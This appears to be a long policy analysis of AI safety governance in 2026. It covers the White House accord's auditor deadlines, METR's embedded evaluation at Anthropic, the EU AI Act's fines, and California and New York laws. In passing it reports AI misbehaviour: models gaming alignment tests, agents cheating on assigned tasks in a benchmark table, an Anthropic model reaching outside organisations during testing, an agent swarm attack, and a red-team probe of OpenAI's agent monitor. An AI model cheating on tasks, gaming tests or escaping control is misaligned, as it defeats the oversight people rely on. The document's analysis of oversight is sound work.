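The accord originally had no dates. The job of setting them went to the White House's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Gold (2026) reports in *White House’s AI task force gets to work* that it adopted its charter on 15 October. This started a 120-day period, ending around 12 February 2027, in which it has to work out how the government should handle AI. Stan (2026) reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that the task force also told companies to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated".

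On 3 December the task force and the six companies agreed on the deadlines below (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

| Deadline | What each company will do | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | Whether the team can stop a release |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | Who qualifies, what the auditor may see, and when the work must finish |
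| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap for technical safety controls | Which controls it must include |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls | How strict they must be |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to convene independent board members to check that the company is keeping its commitments | Whether anyone outside learns the result |

*Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) points out that a company faces no penalty for missing a deadline. Missing one would at least be embarrassing, because anyone can check whether a company has named an auditor. It would be much harder to notice that a company had hired an undemanding one. The independence of the board committees is also uncertain. At Meta, for example, Mark Zuckerberg controls a majority of the shareholder votes and can replace the directors who are supposed to oversee him.

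The companies will also hire their auditors a month before the standards to be audited are due, and each company will write its own standards. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that talk of auditing is premature for a more basic reason. An accountant compares a company's books with settled rules, but nobody has a settled method for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. Companies report results on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training has just taught the models to game the tests.

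The ten-developer example shows how much depends on whether auditors can publish. With no fine, a company that cheats risks only its reputation, and only if the finding comes out. If a finding becomes public with probability *v* and then does damage *R*, honesty pays when

*v*(*p* − *q*)*R* > 6.

With *p* = 0.6 and *q* = 0.1, the damage must exceed 12 if every finding is made public, but 48 if only a quarter are. An auditor who finds most violations but must keep them confidential is therefore a weak deterrent.

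The accord may be only a first step. Zuckerberg called it "a start", Trump said he was considering a ten-person board to police AI safety, and Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House is weighing whether to give the accord legal force. That is doubtful because Trump still opposes federal legislation, according to Duball, and AI executives and investors were among the largest individual donors in 2025 to a political committee aligned with him.

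### Evaluators inside the company

An external auditor may see only the documents a company hands over. *Embedded evaluators* work inside the company, with access comparable to an employee's. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) explains that these evaluators can observe a model during training, follow decisions about its release and talk directly to staff. Embedded evaluators should therefore be able to detect a secret project sooner, which is what Fudenberg and Koh's firms needed to keep pacing.

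Anthropic has gone furthest in trying this. On 15 October it announced that a team from METR had started work. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic supplied them with equipment and workspace. Amodei cites as a precedent bank supervisors, some of whom work inside the banks they oversee, though the comparison is useful mainly for showing how the two arrangements differ.

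| | Auditor under the accord | METR at Anthropic | US bank supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Unspecified | Comparable to an employee's | A legal right to examine the bank |
| Reporting | Unspecified | Publishes its conclusions, but Anthropic can redact evidence | Reports mostly in confidence |
| Funding | The company hires the auditor | METR raises its own money | Largely compulsory fees or central bank income |
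| Who can end the arrangement | The company | Anthropic | Only the government |
| Power to order changes | None announced | None | Yes |

A bank supervisor can keep its findings confidential because it can order the bank to change. METR cannot give Anthropic orders, so its influence depends on what it publishes. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto METR's conclusions. Anthropic can redact non-public information, but METR may disclose the redactions and whether any finding depends heavily on the redacted material.

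METR has used its freedom to disagree. In May 2026, before the embedded arrangement began, it reviewed an Anthropic report on the risks from AI that automates AI research, and publicly said that the report did not adequately support its conclusion (METR, 2026). Among other problems, Anthropic had relied on a staff survey that METR thought was too small and too coarse to reveal much about the risk.

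In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares Anthropic's public report with the private version. The public report said AI had made the company's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and the company considered a true figure above two plausible. METR calculated that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. Someone who read only the public report could not have known how close to two the company thought it was.

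METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also showed the limits of the arrangement. It reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that the details could speed up other developers. That concern is reasonable, since a description of how to automate AI research could make the race faster. But METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers have to trust METR's judgement on points where experts might disagree. One solution would be to show the full evidence to a second evaluator or a government agency that is also bound by confidentiality.

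Some critics doubt that METR is independent enough. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff, close social ties to AI companies and no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to company employees, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant with similar ties might have to withdraw from an audit. After the May and November reviews, it seems an overstatement to say that METR is too close to Anthropic to criticise it. The point about revocable authority is stronger, although dismissing METR would now do some damage to Anthropic's reputation.

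Money creates another conflict of interest. METR raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, so it does not have to rely on Anthropic for income. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists financial independence among its requirements for evaluators and names SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in this kind of work. Accenture's main business is helping companies and governments use AI, so it has a commercial reason to stay on good terms with a leading developer. Anthropic acknowledges there is no settled system for funding independent evaluation.

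Evidence from pollution control suggests that it matters a great deal who chooses and pays the auditors. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to choose and pay their own environmental auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan (2013) tested a system that assigned auditors to factories at random, paid them from a central fund, and rechecked some of their readings. The auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories reduced their pollution. The six companies could copy most of this by paying into a common fund and letting someone else assign the auditors. Random assignment would be harder for AI because so few organisations have the skills to do the audits.

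OpenAI's published work with METR has consisted of shorter projects. METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol before its release in June 2026. In October, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents and had found several new weaknesses. Anthropic had allowed a similar three-week exercise in March. Such exercises can expose flaws in a particular system, but a company could hide a project for three weeks much more easily than for a year.

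### Whether employees can talk to outside monitors

Employees often know about problems before any evaluator does. Duball cites a *New York Times* report that OpenAI staff raised concerns about the security of its models months before the Hugging Face attack, and that the company ignored them. An evaluator who heard such concerns early could press the company to act, but employees would have to feel safe raising them with an outsider.

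On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, 2026) reports both sides. OpenAI described a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared that the company's messages about the firings had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

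The public evidence does not show who is right. A company has legitimate secrets, and even a well-meaning researcher could disclose too much to an evaluator. But OpenAI wrote the rules, investigated the alleged breach and chose the punishment, so outsiders have no independent finding to rely on. METR published its study of OpenAI's monitoring system 13 days after the announcement, so relations between the two did not break down completely.

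The dismissals could discourage other employees from speaking even if OpenAI's account is accurate, because staff may not know which disclosures could get them dismissed. Suppose five employees know about a violation and each has a 20% chance of telling an evaluator. The chance that at least one does is 67%. If fear cuts each person's chance to 5%, the chance that at least one speaks falls to 23%. With the false positive rate at 10%, the fine needed to deter cheating in the ten-developer example rises from about 10 to about 48. The real effect could be worse, since employees who see a colleague dismissed will probably fall silent together.

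Employees who report dangers have patchy legal protection. California's law on frontier AI protects certain employees who report catastrophic dangers to the state attorney general, federal authorities or colleagues with the power to investigate, but it doesn't cover reports to a private evaluator such as METR. An embedded evaluator therefore needs a written agreement that lets it interview staff in private, specifies which information they may share, and refers disputes to someone other than their employer. Employees might still make mistakes, but they would know much better what could get them fired.

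### Amodei's plan to slow the frontier

Embedded evaluators are the first step in the plan Amodei published in September. He wants companies to improve their models more slowly, without halting training, so that safety work can keep up. His first reason is *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI increasingly builds the next generation of AI. He thinks this has sharply accelerated progress since about the summer of 2026. His second reason is the Hugging Face incident. He fears that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the entire internet with a lasting network of hijacked computers.

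Anthropic committed to the first step on its own and wants governments to require it of other frontier companies. In the second step, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. The third step would extend coordination to authoritarian governments, including China, as far as verification allows. Amodei thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to reveal much about the dangers of powerful ones. He now expects that an extra year or two of study could greatly reduce the risk.

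Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, turned these ideas into five principles for American legislation:

1. Companies must assess the risks of their models.
2. Models must undergo testing and auditing.
3. Companies must admit embedded evaluators.
4. Speed limits must prevent full recursive self-improvement.
5. The law must pace the frontier as a whole.

He would let states go further than federal law in most areas and would keep companies liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they had complied with the legislation. Mowshowitz (2026) agrees with both points in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

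A legal requirement would fix the most obvious weakness of Anthropic's arrangement with METR, because a company could no longer end its evaluators' access whenever it liked. It would also bind Microsoft and Amazon if their models were capable enough to fall under the law.

The speed limit looks much harder to write. Anthropic and METR had access to the same internal data and still disagreed about whether the company had plausibly crossed a warning threshold. A regulator enforcing a limit of two would have had to decide whether 1.97 was close enough to act on, when the company had an interest in a lower number and the public could not see most of the evidence. A limit on something easier to count, such as the compute spent on automated research, would be simpler to enforce. But compute would be a worse measure of danger, because a company can learn to do more with the same amount.

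### Whether recruits and customers reward safety

Legislation would be less necessary if safer companies attracted enough talent and business. Amodei calls this process a "Race to the Top". He says many people joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to explain this to the companies they turned down. Once a few recruits have done so, he writes, those companies "almost without fail" become much more interested in the practice. He adds that customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect.

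In the ten-developer example, Amodei's claim means that better recruits and more customers can make up the 6 that a developer loses by contributing. This is plausible for practices that demand little of a developer. Anthropic published a policy in September 2023 that tied stronger safeguards to more dangerous capabilities, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind published comparable ones within about eight months. Embedded evaluation may be spreading the same way, since six companies agreed, within weeks of Amodei's September essay, to hire outside auditors. Government pressure could also explain much of this, through the Seoul summit for the safeguard policies and the White House for the auditors.

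The evidence on recruits is mixed. The venture capital firm SignalFire estimated in 2025 that engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to move the other way. That fits Amodei's account, but a fast-growing company with popular products would attract engineers anyway. Amodei's evidence comes from people he had asked to cite a responsible practice. Mowshowitz likes the tactic but worries that candidates may mention safety to show they fit Anthropic's culture, which would give other companies a false impression of how much safety matters to recruits.

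Customers put weaker pressure on companies to address the largest risks. They notice an agent that deletes their files or fakes a result, so they have good reason to pay for reliability. They have much less reason to pay for protection against a catastrophe that would hurt everyone, whichever product they had bought. Askell and colleagues identified this same problem in 2019.

The strongest evidence against relying on reputation is that even Anthropic, which has the best grade in the Future of Life Institute's index, weakened its pledge to pause, a promise that would have been hard to keep. Amodei says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. Mowshowitz replies that when doing the right thing requires a sacrifice, Anthropic sometimes does it and sometimes doesn't. Amodei also concedes that the strategy works best for whoever is ahead, and that being ahead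 speeds up the whole field. His call for binding legislation implies that he does not expect the rewards to be large enough on their own.

### Public scorecards

Recruits and customers can reward a company for safety only if they can see how safe it is. Public scorecards are meant to show them by comparing companies. The Future of Life Institute's index grades companies' policies and conduct. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker* (2026), launched in early December by the AI security startup Gray Swan, tests the models themselves. It measures how often AI agents cheat on assigned tasks across 25 scenarios.

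| Model | Developer | Runs in which the agent cheated | Developer's grade in the July 2026 index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% | C |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% | C+ |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% | C |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% | F |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% | C |

xAI does badly on both scorecards, but a different company does best on each. The scorecards measure different things, and a company's policies, including its emergency plans, can be better or worse than its models' behavior. A single company grade can also hide large differences between models, since one of Google's models cheated almost eight times as often as another.

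A bad grade penalizes only companies that care about it. Four companies, including xAI, did not answer the institute's survey. xAI's owner signed the White House accord two months after xAI received its F, which suggests that an invitation from the president has more influence than a grade from a campaigning nonprofit. Repeated tests of xAI's later models could show whether signing changed anything.

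The FATF grey list is also a published judgement, and it hurts the listed countries because banks act on it. Nobody plays the banks' role for AI scorecards yet, but large buyers could. A hospital group or a government department might refuse to use any agent that cheated in more than 5% of runs. On Gray Swan's figures, this rule would admit GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 and exclude the other three, so Google would have a clear commercial reason to improve. The rule would also give every developer a reason to train its models to recognise the test, so Gray Swan would have to keep some scenarios secret and replace them regularly.

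## Fines under the EU AI Act and US law

A government can set conditions for selling in its own market without asking foreign companies or their governments to agree. The EU AI Act, which became law in 2024, does this for a market of about 450 million people. It covers any company that offers a general-purpose AI model in the EU, wherever it is based. A company can avoid the Act only by giving up its European customers, whereas Microsoft and Amazon could stay out of the White House accord without losing anything.

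### What the Act requires

A *general-purpose model* is one that can perform many different tasks, like the models behind ChatGPT and Claude. Its provider must document how the model works, both for regulators and for companies that build on it. The provider must also adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training material. Providers outside the EU must also appoint a representative there.

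Providers of models with *systemic risk*, meaning the potential for large-scale harm, have further duties. The Act presumes this risk in any model whose training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Providers must test these models, assess and reduce their risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) includes chemical and biological incidents, cyberattacks and loss of control among these risks.

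Developers who publish a model's weights under a free licence are exempt from the documentation duties and do not need a representative. But the exemption does not cover frontier models (Constantin, 2026, *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*). Meta says its newer model, Muse Wonder, matches ChatGPT and Claude, but it has not said whether it will publish the weights (Constantin, 2026, *Meta says its new Muse model has reached the AI frontier*). If Muse Wonder poses systemic risk, publishing its weights would not remove the safety duties.

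The rules are weaker for people who modify an open-weight model. The Commission's 2025 guidelines treat them as providers only if the modification takes more than about a third of the computing power used to train the original. Removing a model's safeguards takes far less, so the Act's main protection against this is the original developer's risk assessment before release.

### Powers and maximum fines

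The Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models* lists the grounds for a fine, which include supplying misleading information and refusing access to a model. Both intentional and negligent breaches count.

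Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), that access may include source code, model weights and everything the provider's own employees can see. The Commission can also make a provider switch off logs that would show what the inspectors were doing. METR has comparable access at Anthropic, but only for as long as Anthropic allows it.

The same regulation lets the Commission appoint outside experts, but the Commission must consider whether they have had contracts with any provider in the previous 12 months. This check guards against the conflicts of interest that critics see in METR, but it could also disadvantage the few evaluators who know frontier models best.

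Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the company its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. It must also normally let the company's outside lawyers and experts see the evidence. These steps should reduce false positives, although they also delay the penalty. In urgent cases, the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings if the evidence at first sight shows a breach.

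### What signing the Code of Practice earns

A duty to "assess and mitigate" risk leaves a company unsure how much it must do. Independent experts therefore drafted a voluntary Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk.

According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the AI Office concentrates on whether signatories of the code of practice are following it. Non-signatories have to show compliance in some other way, for example by comparing their measures with the code's one by one, and can expect more requests for information and access. *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that signatories also expected smaller fines, and the Act does require the Commission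 to take commitments under the code into account when it sets a fine.

This inducement is much smaller than the one needed in the ten-developer example, because the law applies to everyone who sells in Europe and the code only has to be the easier way to comply.

Most large Western developers signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 full signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. None is a large Chinese developer. xAI signed only the safety chapter because it considered the transparency and copyright rules harmful, Outlook Business (2025) reports. Meta refused to sign. Its global affairs chief, Joel Kaplan, said the code created legal uncertainties and went "far beyond the scope of the AI Act", according to Euronews (2025).

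Refusing to sign is not an offence. OpenAI and Anthropic both signed in full, yet they were the first two developers to face the prospect of a formal investigation.

### The first investigations

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers took effect. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents AI companies, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of systemic-risk models received additional questions. He describes the Office's approach up to then as very cooperative.

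The Commission made more pointed requests after the Hugging Face attack and a second incident that summer, in which an Anthropic model gained access to three outside organisations during testing. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but that the AI Office found the documents insufficient. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that in November the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where the EU was affected, and what the companies had changed.

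The Commission has not fined anyone under these rules. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic could open in December or be delayed to January. A Commission spokesperson said only that it was assessing the companies' replies. A separate law, the AI Omnibus, has postponed the rules on high-risk uses of AI to December 2027 and August 2028, but the duties on frontier models are already enforceable.

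The companies have a serious legal defence because the Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and both incidents happened during tests. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) reports both sides, citing Euronews. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, said the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to testing. An unnamed Commission official replied that the Act becomes enforceable once a model escapes and affects the EU market. The Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

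Scannell's reading looks closer to the text, while the Commission's fits the purpose of the law better. If the courts agree with Scannell, a developer could run its most dangerous systems internally for months without breaching the Act. The recursive self-improvement that Amodei fears would happen mostly during those months. The EU would then have to amend the Act, because a larger fine would not deter conduct that the Act allows.

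### Whether a 3% fine deters

A developer with yearly revenue of $50 billion in both the current and the previous year would face a maximum fine of $1.5 billion, or about 11 days' revenue. If the company could release a new model early by skipping safety tests, and the model added 10% to revenue, half of it profit, each day of early release would be worth about $6.8 million in profit.

| Chance of being caught and fined | Expected fine | In days of revenue | Early release that would earn as much |
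|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $150 million | 1.1 | 22 days |
| 30% | $450 million | 3.3 | 66 days |
| 60% | $900 million | 6.6 | 131 days |
| 100% | $1.5 billion | 11 | 219 days |

Skipping a two-week test would lose money on average at every rate in the table. Skipping six months of testing would gain about $1.25 billion, so the fine would deter it only if the chance of being caught exceeded 83%.

Even these figures overstate the fine's deterrent effect. If regulators also wrongly fined 10% of honest companies, a 30% detection rate would deter only as much as a 20% rate with no mistakes, which corresponds to 44 days. The table also assumes the maximum fine every time. The cap is based on the preceding year's turnover, so it is a smaller share of current revenue for a company that is growing fast. If revenue had doubled from $25 billion, the maximum would be $750 million, or five and a half days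 of current revenue.

The example leaves out the value of getting ahead of a rival, which could be much larger, as it was in Fernández Domingos and Han's race game.

The detection rate is the weakest part of the system. The public knows about the Hugging Face attack and the Anthropic incidents because the companies disclosed them. Bot Mutiny reports that members of the AI Act's expert panel worry that many others go unreported. Before the new powers took effect, Agence Europe reported that 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, three civil society groups and researchers including Stuart Russell complain that the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves. They ask the EU to build the capacity to check claims about computing power and test results. By the arithmetic above, raising detection from 30% to 60% would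 add as much deterrence as doubling the fine, and would also make honest disclosures more credible.

A ban could cost the company more than a fine. If Europe supplied a fifth of its revenue at the same 50% profit margin, a ban would cost it about $5 billion a year, and the losses would exceed the maximum fine after about 110 days. A ban can also work quickly. Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over privacy at the end of March 2023, and OpenAI restored the service four weeks later after making changes. But European customers would lose the product too, so the Commission may be reluctant to ban one that hospitals and banks rely on.

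### Leaving the market and staying out of reach

A company can respond to a fine by leaving the EU market. Because the cap depends on worldwide turnover, the maximum fine is largest relative to European profit for companies that sell little in Europe. If only 1% of the developer's revenue came from the EU, its yearly profit there would be $250 million, and the maximum fine would equal six years of that profit. A developer that did not want to comply would do better to withdraw. Europeans would then lose access to its products but still be exposed to its accidents, since an escaped agent can attack a European server even if its developer has no customers there.

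Developers with no European assets are even harder to penalise. In January 2025, the Italian authority ordered a block on DeepSeek's chatbot after the Chinese company replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The app disappeared from Italian app stores, but anyone in Italy could still download the model's weights elsewhere. The Commission can fine such a company, but it has no practical way to collect the money in China.

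The EU AI Act can put pressure on European businesses that use an open-weight model. Under the Commission's guidelines, if a developer clearly excludes the EU from its licence, a company that builds the model into a product for sale in the EU becomes the model's provider and takes on a provider's duties. A cautious bank or hospital would then avoid a model whose developer supplied no safety documents. Banks enforce FATF's lists in a similar way, and the developer could lose some European business as a result. This pressure would not affect a criminal who had downloaded the model.

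Enforcing the Act against American companies also risks US retaliation. In September 2025, after the Commission fined Google €2.95 billion in a competition case, Trump threatened a trade investigation to nullify such penalties. Nordhaus's climate club depended on outsiders not retaliating, and the EU cannot assume that here. Even if Trump never carries out the threat, officials who expect retaliation may choose smaller fines or slower investigations.

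### Small developers

Critics of uniform rules argue that they favour large companies. If compliance costs €5 million a year, a company with €50 billion in revenue would spend 0.01% of it on compliance, while one with €50 million would spend 10%. The fines add to the imbalance because small providers of general-purpose models face the higher of the two caps, according to the law firm CMS, whereas small firms face the lower one for most other breaches of the Act. A developer with €50 million in revenue could therefore be fined €15 million, or 30% of its revenue.

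The objection about small firms applies more to the paperwork than to the safety duties. Few small firms can afford to train a model with 10²⁵ operations, and the Act's exemption for freely licensed models spares many of them the documentation as well. A model that can help someone attack a power grid is no safer when its developer is small. Safety of this kind is a weakest-link good, meaning that it depends on the least safe developer, so exempting small firms could leave the most dangerous gap. Public funding for testing would reduce their burden without lowering the standard.

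California and New York, by contrast, reserve their main duties for developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. This threshold protects start-ups, but it also lets a well-funded laboratory train a frontier model without those duties until its revenue passes that level.

### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, both rely mainly on disclosure. Both apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. A model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations would therefore be subject to the EU's systemic-risk duties but not to either state law.

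| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main safety duties | Test models, reduce risks, secure them | Publish a safety framework and follow it; report on new models | Similar to California's |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the code | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
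| Protection for whistleblowers | EU whistleblower law; confidential channel to the AI Office | Specific protection for safety staff; anonymous internal channel at large developers | General state employment law |

The penalties are tiny for a large developer. For a company with annual revenue of $50 billion, California's maximum equals about ten minutes of revenue, and New York's higher maximum equals about half an hour. New York's legislature originally passed penalties of $10 million and $30 million, along with a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated a final version with lower penalties and no ban.

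SB 53 may still achieve more than its penalty alone would, because it makes a company's own promises legally binding. A large developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and the state attorney general can sue if the developer breaks that framework or makes a materially false statement about the risk. A developer may still weaken its framework, so Anthropic or OpenAI could drop a pledge to pause, but it would have to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

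The state's whistleblower rules support this. A large developer must let employees report dangers anonymously and update them monthly on its response. An employee who suffers retaliation can sue and recover legal fees. But the protection covers only people whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious incidents, so an engineer on another team who noticed a problem might have to rely on weaker general laws. New York's act adds no whistleblower protection.

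Both laws face pressure from the federal government. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That December, Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatening some states' broadband funding. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so overriding one requires an act of Congress or a court ruling. An act of Congress looks less likely after the Democrats won both chambers in November 2026. According to the Financial Times report that Uuk summarises, they won partly because of voters' concerns about AI and data centres.

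Congress could also add penalties. *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026) reports that Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced a bill in September with fines of up to $250,000 per violation per day. That is far more than either state can impose for a long-running breach, but the maximum daily fine for one violation is still less than 0.2% of the daily revenue of a company with $50 billion in annual revenue.

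### Public promises as claims to consumers

Federal law already offers another way to punish a company that breaks its promises. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects American consumers, opened an investigation of AI companies in the summer of 2026. In October it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations, as CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* reports. Axios first reported the story in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026). The agency wants documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, but it has not accused either company of breaking the law.

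The FTC Act bans unfair or deceptive business practices. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. Suppose a developer sells subscriptions by advertising that outside experts test every model before release, and then releases one without outside testing. The FTC could treat the promise as a false claim about the product, even though it was voluntary. The same reasoning could apply to commitments under the White House accord, if companies cite them to customers.

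Such a case would be easier to prove for some promises than for others. A customer who lets an agent run a business's computers plainly cares whether the developer tested it for hacking. It is less obvious that anyone chooses a chatbot because its maker has promised to pause before building superintelligence, and a court might decide that the promise did not affect the purchase. The FTC can also pursue a practice as *unfair* even if the developer made no promise, but it must show that the practice causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid, and that the benefits do not outweigh the harm.

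The agency usually cannot fine a company for a first deceptive claim. It can obtain an order requiring the company to stop, and then seek penalties if the company violates that order. Facebook, for example, settled charges in 2012 that it had deceived users about their privacy, and in 2019 it paid $5 billion for violating the settlement. The penalty was about 9% of its revenue in the previous year, three times the share that the EU AI Act allows. But the penalty came seven years after the settlement, and a frontier developer could release many generations of models in that time.

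Treating promises as enforceable also gives companies a reason to promise less. A careful lawyer would replace "we will pause" with "we may consider pausing". SB 53 and the EU code limit this response because the companies they cover must publish a safety framework. But the frameworks can still be vague, and neither California nor the FTC can easily punish a company for keeping a weak promise.

Outside evaluators could supply evidence that a company broke a stronger one. CBS reported that the FTC planned to ask METR for information too, according to Bot Mutiny's *FTC Confirms Probe of OpenAI, Anthropic Over Consumer Risks* (2026). Such requests could make enforcement more effective, but a company may show evaluators less if it expects their notes to reach a regulator. A company can't limit access this way when the regulator has a legal right to it, as the AI Office does.

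## Subsidies, matched funding and insurance: changing the price of safety

Fines and bans make it expensive for a company to neglect safety. A government or private fund can also lower the cost of safety, and a court can make a company pay for an accident it caused. Both methods leave the decision to the company, so they work only if they apply to the companies whose choices matter.

### Who pays for safety in an AI supply chain

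Most businesses that use AI pay a provider such as OpenAI for access to a model and then adapt it. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models how much safety work each side does when both care only about profit. In one example, competing travel agencies run their chatbots on the same provider's model. If a chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, this hurts the agency's reputation but not the provider's.

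The provider first decides how much to spend on safety training, then negotiates a fee with each agency. Next, the agencies decide whether to pay for more safety training of their own before competing for customers. An agency will pay more for a safer model, which gives the provider some reason to invest. But because the fee is negotiated, the provider collects only part of what its safety work is worth to the agencies, so it invests too little.

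Tsoy's formulas show how large the effect is. Suppose ten agencies each want 8 units of safety training, and a unit costs 1 whoever buys it. The provider's training reaches all ten agencies but is less relevant to travel, so *n* units count as only √*n* for each agency. The provider starts with one unit free. If it charges flat subscriptions and keeps half the gains from its work, it provides only 6.25 units, although 25 would be cheapest for the industry.

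| | Provider spends | Each agency spends | Industry total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheapest for the industry | 24 | 3 | 54 |
| Provider keeps half the gains | 5.25 | 5.5 | 60.25 |

The chatbots are equally safe in both rows, but in the second, the agencies repeat work that the provider could have done once. If the agencies do no training of their own, the provider's underinvestment makes the chatbots less safe.

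Competition, by contrast, pushes the agencies to spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's combined profit, because a safer chatbot takes customers from rivals. That is not necessarily too much for society, since the industry's profit leaves out most of the harm to customers.

Tsoy then works out what a regulator could do.

| Intervention | Effect on safety investment | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
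| Minimum safety level for finished products | Raises it if the minimum exceeds what agencies already do | Agencies may stop using AI if the minimum is too strict |
| Audited minimum for the provider | Provider does more, but agencies may do less in response | Provider may leave the market |
| Higher fines for accidents | Raises it | Lowers profits and may slow adoption |
| Subsidy to agencies | Raises it if agencies do some training themselves | Costs public money |
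| Subsidy to the provider | Raises the total only if agencies do no training themselves | Costs public money |

The last row is a warning for anyone who funds safety research at frontier developers. If agencies are already topping up the provider's work, each extra unit of benefit from the provider lets them do one unit less, so the subsidy saves the industry money without making any chatbot safer.

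The model assumes perfect enforcement and covers only errors that more training data steadily reduces, such as toxic replies. It does not cover catastrophes, where the provider's incentive is probably even weaker because most victims would not be customers.

### Pledges that bind only if others pledge

The agencies in Tsoy's model would gain by jointly paying the provider to do more, but separate negotiations never produce that payment. An *assurance contract*, the arrangement crowdfunding sites use, could produce it. Each party promises to contribute if enough others promise too, and if too few do, nobody owes anything.

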